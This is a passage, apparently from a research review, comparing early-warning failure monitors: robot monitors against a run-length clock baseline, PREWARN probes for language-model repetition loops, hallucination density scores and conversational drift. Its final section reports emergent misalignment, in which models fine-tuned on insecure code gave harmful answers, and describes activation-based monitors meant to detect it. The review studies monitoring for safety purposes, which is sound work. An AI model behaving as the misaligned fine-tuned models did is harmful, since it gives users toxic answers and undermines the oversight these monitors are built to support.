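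The layer-16 probe also gave many warnings, averaging 3.32 separate ones per run when Mahato and Ren set its threshold so that 5% of steps on ordinary images would exceed it. Some may have been justified, since many runs on ordinary images fail, but an operator who had to respond to three warnings in every run would probably soon ignore them. Mahato and Ren set the threshold using the same runs on which they counted the warnings, so the average could differ on new runs.

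The study does not compare the probe with the step number. When a run fails by reaching the time limit, the steps before the failure are its last steps, so the step number alone would rank them above all earlier steps in the run. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be measuring progress through the task.

### The clock ceiling

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, turned the step counter into a baseline for any robot monitor. Their audit starts from how researchers usually run these tests. A successful run stops as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failing run usually continues to the time limit. If an alarm at any step counts, a clock with no sensors can detect failures by waiting until most of the successes have ended. (Length can give away failures in generated text too.)

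A monitor can fairly use elapsed time, since an operator always knows it. But the score from elapsed time alone shows how much of a monitor's accuracy could come from run length.

The best possible score follows from the lengths of the runs. Let $F_S(\tau)$ be the share of successful runs that have ended by step $\tau$, and $F_F(\tau)$ the same share for failed runs. A clock that fires at step $\tau$ raises an alarm in exactly the runs that are still going. It therefore flags $1 - F_F(\tau)$ of the failures and correctly stays silent in $F_S(\tau)$ of the successes. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two,

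$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\right],$$

which is highest at the step where the gap between the two shares is largest. With $D^+ = \max_\tau [F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)]$, the ceiling for any clock is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D^+).$$

Suppose 90% of successful runs end by step 20 and every failed run continues to step 50. A clock that flags any run still going after step 20 catches every failure and wrongly flags 10% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.95. If the remaining successes all end by step 49, a clock that flags only runs still going after step 49 has a balanced accuracy of 1, but the failed runs then have only one step left.

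Römer and colleagues foresaw that a monitor could raise its accuracy by waiting, so they introduced a time-weighted accuracy, in which a failure flagged at step $t$ of a possible $T$ counts as $1 - t/T$ instead of 1. In the example, the clock that fires at step 20 scores about 0.75, and the one that waits until step 49 scores about 0.5, the same as a monitor that never fires.

Li and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 published sets of robot runs, some of which overlap. It was at least 0.76 in 21 sets. In the other four, most successful runs also lasted until the time limit, so a run's length was little help in telling success from failure. They credit the developers of two earlier robot monitors, SAFE and RESCUE, with recognising the problem.

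Li and colleagues also tested the mechanism on new data, following a plan fixed in advance. GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot policy, made 816 attempts at four simulated tasks. When every run continued to a fixed length, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When they cut the same runs off at the moment of success, it rose to 0.965 (95% confidence interval 0.946 to 0.981). They point out that the test's design made this result almost certain, because every failure lasts to the limit. The experiment does show that GR00T's successes end early enough for run length to distinguish them from failures.

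### FIPER against the clock

Li and colleagues reran FIPER's published code and evaluated a clock with the same procedure. They set the clock's thresholds from the same successful runs, without using the lengths of the test runs. "Best clock" in the table does use those lengths and is an upper bound on the clock's performance.

| Task | FIPER, accuracy | Clock, accuracy | Best clock, accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
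|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On Stacking, run length separates successes from failures almost perfectly, but the clock never raised an alarm because its threshold came from the longest successful runs.

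The large gap on PushT comes mostly from false alarms. Both monitors flagged nearly every failure, but FIPER raised an alarm in 56% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock. The clock had few false alarms because it went off only after most successful runs had ended, which is too late for an operator who wants to step in early.

The clock never had significantly better time-weighted accuracy than FIPER, and it did clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel. Li and colleagues had said in advance that they would count this in FIPER's favour. However, the best clock chosen in hindsight would score 0.646 on Stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER on both.

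Even if a clock scores as well as FIPER, FIPER may be detecting something other than elapsed time. To check, Li and colleagues found the step by which 95% of the calibration successes had ended on each task, then counted how many of FIPER's correct alarms came later. The share was 3% on Stacking, 21% on PushT, 22% on Sorting and 34% on Pretzel, so on these tasks most correct alarms came while some successful runs were still going. On PushChair, where FIPER had its highest accuracy, the share was 70%, although that test had only ten failures.

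FIPER's published figures are also inflated because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of threshold that gave the best time-weighted accuracy on the test runs. When Li and colleagues made this choice on half of the runs and tested it on the other half, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on Pretzel.

Sentinel is more affected by run length because it adds up its scores from the start of the run, so the total tends to grow with time whatever the robot does. Römer and colleagues had already noticed that such totals separate failed runs mostly by their length. The clock's balanced accuracy under Sentinel's own rule was between 0.89 and 1.00. Mahalanobis distance, one of the density scores released with Sentinel, reached 0.93 to 1.00 in the six sets of PushT runs that included it. This is not strong evidence for density monitoring, because the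 clock scored in a similar range.

### Comparing runs at the same step

A fairer test is to take only the runs still going at a given moment and check whether the monitor has already raised an alarm in the ones that will fail. A baseline that uses only elapsed time makes the same prediction for all of these runs, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

Li and colleagues did this at a quarter of each task's maximum length, when nearly all runs on the three simulated tasks were still going.

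| Task | FIPER, whole run | FIPER, by a quarter of the maximum length | 95% interval for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.547 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.601 | 0.57–0.63 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.533 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.669 | 0.49–0.84 |

FIPER beats guessing on Sorting and Stacking, so it provides some early information that elapsed time does not. The amount is small, though some drop in accuracy is natural early in a run, when the monitor has less data. On Sorting, FIPER's accuracy among the runs still going rose to 0.634 by the halfway point. On PushT, it did not clearly beat guessing at any of the times tested. Too few successful PushChair runs were still going to allow a comparison.

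The novelty score alone did at least as well as FIPER at the quarter mark, scoring 0.575 on Sorting and 0.650 on Stacking, whereas FIPER was well ahead in Römer and colleagues' average over whole runs. On Sorting, 14 of the 15 pairs among the clock and the audit's five monitors reversed order between whole runs and the quarter mark. The reversal is less certain without the clock. Still, accuracy over whole runs is a poor basis for choosing a monitor to give early alarms. SAFE uses an older remedy, which is to cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one. On Sorting, choosing a monitor from these shortened runs worked as well as using the quarter mark.

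The result was stronger for GR00T. Li and colleagues scored its runs by how far the camera images lay from images of successful runs. Among runs still going at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the maximum length, the AUROC for eventual failure was 0.731, 0.759 and 0.682. Elapsed time can't explain these figures, because each compares runs at the same point. But the analysis was exploratory, and the robot's position and movements might have given the same information.

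They found an even higher AUROC, 0.94 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.00), in a small study of the real PushChair runs. They represented each image using a standard image classifier and measured how far it lay from its nearest neighbours among images of successful runs. They used only the opening steps, when all ten successful runs and all ten failed runs were still under way.

The density score's apparent ability to warn of failure proved fragile. Li and colleagues altered the monitor's copy of the images but left the recorded runs and their outcomes unchanged.

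| Change to the monitor's images | Average novelty score | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.94 |
| 30% darker | 0.040 | 0.94 |
| Strong blur | 0.240 | 0.47 |
| Black square over a quarter of the image | 0.433 | 0.33 |

Blurring the images raised their novelty scores about sevenfold, and the scores no longer identified failures. An operator with a dirty monitoring camera would see novelty rise sharply on every run, including those about to succeed.

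### What images add to the robot's own movements

A monitor can read the robot's joint positions and recent actions with almost no extra computation. To test whether images improve failure prediction, Li and colleagues trained one model to predict failure from the task, the elapsed time, and the robot's position and actions. A second model received the same inputs plus an image-novelty score, the distance from the current image to its five nearest neighbours among images of successful runs. They froze both models before collecting new runs with GR00T.

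The first test used 416 runs across four tasks. One task had only four successes left at the quarter mark, and the plan required at least five, so the researchers did not count the test as evidence either way. The second test used 1,248 runs on two tasks, one with a carrot and one with a spoon.

| Task | AUROC without images | AUROC with image novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 0.806 | 0.804 |
| Spoon | 0.738 | 0.746 |
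| Average | 0.7717 | 0.7752 |

The average gain was 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), which means that about 35 more of every 10,000 pairs of one failed and one successful run were ranked correctly. The gain is probably real for these tasks and starting positions, but it is far below 0.02, the threshold Li and colleagues had set beforehand for a gain that matters in practice.

Vision may still be useful for predicting failure. GR00T chooses its actions based on images of the scene, so the first model already received some visual information through those actions. The image score also came from a separate network, and GR00T's own activations might add more. But developers who propose monitoring those activations would now have to show that they predict failure better than a record of the robot's movements does. Neither the FIPER nor the OpenVLA study made that comparison.

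### The last moment to intervene

Li and colleagues say it has not been established that monitors give useful warning before a failure begins, that their alarms depend on what the camera shows, or that acting on the alarms helps. Their own measurements cover whether a run eventually fails, but not when the failure began. They considered using the loss of a grasp as the onset, but in 14 of the successful development runs the robot appeared to lose its grip before it first succeeded. Their audit dates from November 2026, so the monitors' developers have had little time to respond.

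In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) find the last step at which an emergency stop can still prevent a failure, which is a more useful reference point than the onset. Their robot arm carries a box on a flat plate at full speed, and a run fails if the box falls off. They replay each failed run with a stop at different steps. If the box falls at step 80, they first try stopping at step 40. If that saves the box, they try step 60, and so on until stopping at one step works and stopping at the next doesn't. An alarm after the last step that works and before the fall would count as early by the usual definition, but it would come too late for a stop to save the box.

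This method suits a simulator, which can repeat a run exactly. Shangguan and colleagues also used it on a physical robot, where they had to set up the scene again for each attempt. The method finds the latest moment at which one particular response can still help. A gentler response, such as slowing down, might have to start sooner.

All the novelty scores tested on these runs, including random network distillation, flagged every run. They therefore caught every failure, but in simulation only 37% to 39% of their alarms were correct, which is the rate at which the runs failed. Random network distillation raised its alarms after 17% to 27% of the movement, so it would have stopped the robot early in every run, including the majority that succeeded.

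Shangguan and colleagues report better results from a network that tracks how the box moves relative to the plate. This network has an advantage over the novelty scores because it was trained on labelled failures, and it monitors the physical scene instead of a policy's activations. They didn't test FIPER, which might have avoided some of the false alarms because it also requires the policy to be uncertain.

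## Do a language model's activations warn before its output goes wrong?

Text can be a cleaner test of early warning than robot tasks, because some failures in text begin at a definite token. A monitor can check the activations for each token as the model generates it. If the monitor raises an alarm before the failure starts, the operator can stop the response or generate another one.

### How PREWARN scores an alarm

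PREWARN, a protocol that De Negri and colleagues published in November 2026, applies to any failure whose first token somebody has marked. It has three steps:

1. Fix the threshold on validation data. The operator chooses a false-alarm budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable share of healthy responses that contain any alarm. The threshold is the smallest $\tau$ that stays within it:
$$\frac{\text{number of healthy responses with } m_r \ge \tau}{n} \le \beta,$$
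where $n$ is the number of healthy validation responses and $m_r$ is the highest score of any token in response $r$.
2. Run the monitor over each test response, token by token. It may use only what is available when the model writes that token, and it flags the token if its score reaches the threshold.
3. Compare the flags with the marked onset.

The budget applies to whole responses, not single checks, so with a budget of 5% and 1,000 healthy validation responses, at most 50 of those responses may contain a flagged token.

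Three measures describe the warning:

- Warning coverage is the share of tokens flagged in the 256 positions just before the onset.
- The early-warning rate is the share of failures whose first alarm precedes the onset, counting only failures that raised an alarm.
- The lead is the median distance from the first alarm to the onset.

Suppose a loop begins at token 1,000, and the monitor flags 64 of the 256 tokens before it, the first at token 850. Warning coverage for this response is 25%, and the first alarm comes 150 tokens early. None of the three measures is enough alone. A monitor that flags half of all tokens gets high warning coverage even if its flags are unrelated to the coming failure, so the protocol also includes the number of tokens flagged before that 256-token window.

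### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues tested the protocol on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it runs out of tokens. They used Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned models with open weights. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, code, medical reasoning and instruction following.

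Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the responses that hit the limit and quoted the text where each loop began. Human reviewers then checked every such response in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops but moved the onset in 26% of the confirmed Apertus cases. In ten Apertus responses, the model had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so alarms raised after the loop began would have looked like early warnings.

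A strict convention sets the onset at the first token of the repeating pattern's first appearance, when no reader could yet tell that the pattern would repeat.

The main monitors are linear probes trained specifically for this failure. De Negri and colleagues fitted them to labelled loops (567 for Apertus, 1,411 for Llama and 1,668 for Mistral). The target switches from 0 to 1 at 256 tokens before the loop begins. A "frozen" probe uses activations the model already computes. An "adapted" probe is trained together with small adjustments to the layers beneath it, so it requires a second pass through those layers.

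The table gives results for the frozen probes at a 5% false-alarm budget. Random alarms flag every token with the same small probability.

| Model | Loops tested | Probe's early-warning rate | Probe's median first alarm | Best untrained baseline's early-warning rate | Random alarms' early-warning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 66% | 172 tokens before onset | 30% | 25% |
| Llama | 284 | 59% | 137 tokens before onset | 36% | 34% |
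| Mistral | 315 | 26% | 108 tokens after onset | 20% | 17% |

On Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop's onset, a range that includes the adapted probes at their best layers. On Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the loops, but the median first alarm always came after the onset, so they are useful there only for detecting loops that have already started.

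The six untrained baselines use the response's length, the repetition in its text or the model's confidence. None warned much more often than random alarms. Repetition becomes measurable only after the pattern has completed one cycle, and confidence rises only when the model starts copying the previous cycle.

On Apertus, adapting the layers under the probe raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%, but the early-warning rate rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came long before the onset, in responses that already had an early warning.

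Even these alarms are hard for an operator to trust because failures are rare. Loops made up 3.2% of the Apertus test responses. The frozen probe caught all 116, about 76 of them before the loop began, but its false-alarm rate of 5.6% implies nearly 200 false alarms on healthy responses, so only about one alarm in four came before a loop. That may be acceptable if the operator just generates a new response after each alarm, but De Negri and colleagues haven't yet tested whether acting on the alarms helps.

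An earlier loop detector by Duan and colleagues, also a trained classifier, had much longer leads of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. De Negri and colleagues report that it caught 64% to 76% of loops early but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

### Why AUROC misses the difference

De Negri and colleagues compute an AUROC for whole responses by giving each response the score of its highest-scoring token. For the Apertus probe, this AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A developer who chose a layer by AUROC could therefore lose most of that coverage.

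A rule that flags only the last token of a response that hits the length limit reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models and beat every probe on Llama and Mistral. It works because every loop runs to the limit and few healthy responses do. But it can't give early warning, because the response has already reached the limit by the time the rule flags it.

De Negri and colleagues also ranked 27 probes on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, and checked how well each ranking predicted the probes' ranking by warning coverage on the test data. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.33 for the ranking by AUROC and 0.94 for the ranking by warning coverage.

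### Is the probe measuring length?

Elapsed time explained much of the apparent success of robot monitors, and response length may have a similar effect here. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after a healthy response would have ended. The probes also flag more tokens in healthy responses as the responses get longer, and De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that position may account for part of the signal.

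The published figures allow a rough check. The rule that fires at token 4,096 has a median delay of 3,276 tokens on Apertus, 2,958 on Llama and 3,688 on Mistral, so the median loop begins near token 820 on Apertus, 1,138 on Llama and 408 on Mistral. Mistral, the only model without useful warnings, therefore has the earliest loops, where length would help least. De Negri and colleagues suggest instead that Mistral's activations may contain little sign of a loop until it begins. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations.

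The comparison doesn't include an alarm based only on length, for example one raised when a response runs longer than 95% of healthy responses. Such an alarm would allow the same rate of false alarms and, unlike the rule that waits for the limit, could sometimes come before the onset. However, length alone can't easily explain why the frozen probes on Apertus and Llama flag more tokens as the onset approaches.

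The warnings also transferred poorly to new kinds of prompt. On two sources left out of training (competitive programming and medical reasoning), the early-warning rate of the frozen probes fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. These probes still detected almost every loop, but usually after it had begun. The early-warning rate of the adapted probes fell less, and on Apertus they warned before almost all of the 24 loops in the new sources.

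### Distance scores on hidden states

PREWARN's untrained baselines don't include a density score. The evidence on density in language models comes instead from studies of wrong answers and hallucinations (statements that the model's sources or training don't support).

A density score needs a sample of the training manifold, which is hard to get for a language model because developers often keep the training text secret and it is too large to process again. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, add that a small sample could easily be biased because the text is so varied. Researchers therefore usually fit the score to a smaller set of prompts or responses for the task at hand. A large distance then means that a prompt or response is unlike this reference set, though it may still resemble something in the training data.

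*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks. The study used three older models, Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models, because human annotations of hallucinations were available for their responses. The table gives the AUROC for detecting bad responses, averaged over the three models.

| Score | Claims not in the supplied documents | Wrong short answers | Poorly supported long answers | Accepting an invented entity as real |
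|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Neither distance beat guessing on any task, and each ranked among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 task-model combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response need not look unusual, because the model produces it the same way it produces a correct one.

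An AUROC of 0.27 is far enough below 0.5 to be informative. If we reversed the score, treating typical responses as suspicious, the AUROC would be 0.73, the highest in that column. But an operator would have to know in advance to reverse the score, and on short answers the reversed score would still be no better than guessing.

Token probabilities outperform density scores partly because they reflect response length. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the response gets longer. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, and the AUROC then drops below 0.5 on two of the four tasks. A plain token count does best on those same two tasks.

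The usual calculation averages the representations of all the tokens in a response and measures how far that average lies from the centre. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) suspected that this averaging discards too much information. In their tests on newer Llama and Gemma models, such scores were mostly no better than rejecting responses at random. Averages over more tokens tend to lie closer to the centre, which might help explain why long, hallucinated responses looked typical in Agnimo and colleagues' results.

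Their alternative measures a distance for each token, then averages the distances. It also fits the mean and covariance only to tokens from correct answers. Both changes helped, and using only correct answers helped most on medical questions and questions about common misconceptions. The best results usually came from middle layers. But this version needs someone to mark which answers are correct, which removes one of the main advantages of a density score.

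The full method needs still more labels, because it fits a regression that predicts answer quality from the distances at all layers. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how much the remaining answers improve when an operator rejects the most suspicious ones first. A score of 1 means the improvement is as large as possible, and 0 means it is no better than random rejection. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the relative distance:

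| Questions | Response probability | Trained density score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Science passages | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| School mathematics | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The density score helps a lot on mathematics and exams but little on trivia. It is also fragile under the kind of shift it is supposed to detect. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined score on other datasets, its result on common misconceptions fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 from probability alone. On exams it still scored 0.68, well above probability alone. A different way of combining density and probability lost less, scoring 0.28 on misconceptions and 0.77 on exams.

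Liu and colleagues took another idea from OOD detection that avoids most of the need for training data. A language model chooses its next token much as a classifier chooses a class, so they measured how far the last representation $z$ lies from the point where the choice would change. For the preferred token $\hat c$ and an alternative $c$, with output weights $w$ and offsets $b$, the distance is about

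$$\frac{\left|(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat c} - b_c)\right|}{\|w_{\hat c} - w_c\|}.$$

They divided this by the distance of $z$ from an estimated centre of the training representations, then averaged the result over the most likely alternatives and over the whole response. On common-sense questions, this score detected a small Llama model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for average token probability. On two sets of mathematics problems, the score's AUROC was 0.76 on both, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for average token probability. The advantage can shrink when answers are only a few words long.

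This score measures closeness to a decision boundary, as softmax confidence does in an image classifier, not how many training examples lie nearby. Its success therefore isn't evidence that density can warn of failure. Liu and colleagues also tested a second score and found that estimating the training centre from sample questions worked worse than calculating it from the model's output weights (0.63 against 0.66).

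None of these studies measures lead time. They score finished responses or, in one test by Vazhentsev and colleagues, finished claims. The token-level distances are available while the model is generating text, so a developer could test them with PREWARN, but no one has done so yet. De Negri and colleagues describe one study, by Itkin, that dates the onset of hallucinations. It measures how long after the onset an alarm comes and counts any alarm before the onset as a miss.

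### What do hidden states add?

Trained monitors of hidden states often detect wrong answers well, but the output may already reveal much of the same information. In a small test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scored answers by how far their hidden states lay along a direction calibrated to correctness. This score had an AUROC of 0.693, a clear gain over the 0.578 from one simple baseline, the answer's log-probability.

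Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a much stronger baseline that combined the prompt, the text of the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added a trained score from the hidden states and measured how much AUROC changed on two cybersecurity tasks, with a Qwen model and a Llama model.

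On the first task, the models had to recall the official code for an attack technique or software weakness, and an invented code counted as an error. Hidden states improved on the baseline by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, since a classifier given only the codes in Qwen's answers reached 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052) when the baseline also included the full text of its response.

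Hidden states alone detected errors better on the first task, but they improved on the baseline less there. This supports Gao's point that a good score alone doesn't justify monitoring latent space. It doesn't settle whether hidden states are useful for early warning, because Li, Ma and Wang's baseline uses the finished answer, which isn't available to a monitor in advance.

### Warnings across a conversation

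A monitor has more time in a conversation, where it can raise an alarm several turns before a bad answer. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested this with nine language models. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages that challenged the answer. The paper defined failure as the first turn on which the model answered inconsistently.

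The study reports that drift in meaning preceded these failures, but the drift is not in the models' activations. A separate network turned the text into vectors, and most of the drift measures compare the user's messages with each other:

$$D_t = 1 - \cos(e_{t-1}, e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the vector for the user's message at turn $t$. Another measure compares the new message with the conversation so far. All of them can be computed without access to the model, so they are evidence about input drift at most.

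Li and colleagues fitted a survival model, a statistical model of the time until an event, to these measures and a few others. If $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated chance of getting past turn $t$ without a failure, the risk over the next two turns is

$$1 - \frac{\hat S(t+2)}{\hat S(t)}.$$

If 80% of conversations are expected to survive turn 3 and 60% to survive turn 5, the risk at turn 3 is 25%. The monitor raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold set using the training conversations.

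On 140 test conversations, the monitor alerted before 76% of the 88 failures, with a median lead of two turns. It also alerted in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed consistent. A simpler monitor that used only a drift threshold alerted before 62% of the failures and in 32% of the consistent conversations.

These alerts were real advance warnings, because they came before the dated onset of failure and the threshold didn't depend on the test data. The run-length problem from the robot tests also works against the monitor here, since consistent conversations last all eight turns and so have more chances to trigger a false alert. But nearly two thirds of the test conversations failed. If only 5% failed and the monitor's detection and false-alert rates stayed the same, about one alert in six would precede a failure.

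It is less clear how much of the warning comes from drift. The survival model also uses the identity of the language model, the subject and the difficulty, and some combinations of these may fail more often. The follow-up messages come from fixed templates, so a jump in drift may partly reflect which template the user just sent. Li and colleagues don't compare the monitor with predictions based on the turn number or the language model's confidence.

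They also report that cumulative drift protects against failure, but a conversation has to last a long time to accumulate a lot of drift. Elsewhere, they describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used a model's activations to score six traits, such as toxicity and sycophancy. They took the scores at the last token of the user's message, just before the model began its reply, using a direction for each trait derived from labelled examples of the trait and its opposite. In an experiment with 246 people, those who saw the scores were better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behaviour. The study didn't measure whether a score rises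 some turns before a harmful reply.

### Curvature of a conversation

In *Geometry of Divergence*, published in August 2026, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed a model's own hidden states from turn to turn. They recorded the state $h_t$ from one middle layer at the end of each user message and calculated

$$\kappa_t = \cos(h_t - h_{t-1},\; h_{t-1} - h_{t-2}).$$

This measure is called temporal curvature, although a lower value means a sharper change of direction. If the state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (2, 0), $\kappa$ is 1. If it returns to (0, 0) instead, $\kappa$ is −1. A second signal, the variance slope, is positive if the states spread out as the conversation continues and negative if they draw together. Neither signal needs training data, because both compare the conversation only with its own earlier turns.

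The tasks were mathematics, coding, and customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six combinations of task and model, failed attempts had a lower average $\kappa$ than successful ones, by 0.03 to 0.15. Their states also spread out less, though this difference was not statistically significant on the airline task.

Typical values of $\kappa$ were mostly negative, even in successful attempts. States scattered at random around a fixed point would give about −0.5, so negative values don't necessarily mean that the model kept reversing course.

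Failed attempts also lasted longer. Liang and colleagues lined up the turns to correct for this, but their main comparison averages each attempt over all its turns, so late turns, which only long attempts have, may still affect the result. They don't identify when a failure starts, so they don't measure a lead time.

They did test whether acting on the signal helps, which few monitoring studies do. On the two customer-service tasks, two Qwen models could either answer directly or first write out a chain of reasoning. The monitor switched reasoning on when a signal crossed its threshold. Every policy except "never reason" also used reasoning on the first two turns. The table averages the results over both tasks and both models.

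| When the model reasons | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Always | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| When the variance slope crosses its threshold | 38.1% | 94,800 |
| When curvature crosses its threshold | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| When a trained classifier predicts failure | 39.7% | 96,400 |

Liang and colleagues' main result is a rise from 24.1% to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens. We can reproduce those numbers from the published figures only by taking the better of the two signals in each of the four settings, which an operator couldn't pick in advance. More importantly, most of the gain comes from reasoning on the first two turns, before either signal exists. Curvature adds about 4.5 percentage points to the gain from those turns. That estimate may be too high, because the curvature threshold differs between settings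 and seems to come from a search over the same tasks.

It is also unclear whether the signals work by anticipating failure. As published, the variance rule switches reasoning on when the slope is high, although a high slope was typical of successful attempts. The rule still beat both fixed schedules on average, so occasional reasoning might help at many points, whether or not a failure is approaching. Comparing the rule with reasoning equally often at randomly chosen turns would test this, but Liang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

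## Does internal drift come before changed behaviour during fine-tuning?

In the tests so far, the inputs changed while the model's weights stayed fixed. Fine-tuning instead produces model drift, some of which is a normal part of learning. Developers want to know whether this drift can also reveal harm from the training before the model's answers do.

Emergent misalignment is one such harm, in which narrow training makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it as teaching material.

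*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) suggests why the effects of fine-tuning might be visible inside a model. Giordani compared a Qwen coding model at three stages: before instruction tuning, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The instruction-tuned version gave a low probability to an answer about killing people, while the other two gave it similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani concludes that the insecure code had eroded the earlier safety training. The study also found a direction in activation space that both insecure code and harmful answers activate. A monitor could track movement along such a direction using prompts unrelated to the training data. But the study compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether the internal change comes before the change in behaviour.

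### The trait-space monitor

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, published in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.
2. Before fine-tuning, write five system prompts that call for a trait and five that call for its opposite. Combine each with the same 30 questions, and save one layer's activation at the last token of the input. The trait's direction $d_t$ is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1.
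3. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average their activations to get $\bar h^{(k)}$. The drift along each trait is
$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t,$$
divided by the length of the original average $\bar h^{(0)}$.
4. Feed the seven drift values to a random forest (an average of many decision trees), which predicts the current rate of misaligned answers. Flag the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

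Suppose the harmlessness direction is (1, 0) and the average activation moves from (3, 1) to (2.4, 1.8). It has moved one unit, with a change of −0.6 along the harmlessness direction. A move from (3, 1) to (3.6, 1.8) is also one unit long but changes harmlessness by +0.6, so a measure of drift size gives both moves the same value.

The random forest needs past training runs with measured rates of misaligned answers, so the monitor is closer to a linear probe than to a density score. To measure this rate, Nghiem and colleagues had the model answer 72 open-ended questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and they counted any coherent answer that scored below 30 as misaligned.

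The monitor was calibrated separately for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless dataset that included some harmful requests. It was then tested on three other datasets, which contained number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong professional advice. Across 468 test checkpoints from 36 runs, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

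| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along all seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along the main axis of the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the drift, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the change in the weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

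The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The low false-flag rate depends partly on the random forest. Another method based on decision trees, using the same seven traits, missed 2.3% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. Tests on the calibration data had given no clear reason to prefer the random forest.

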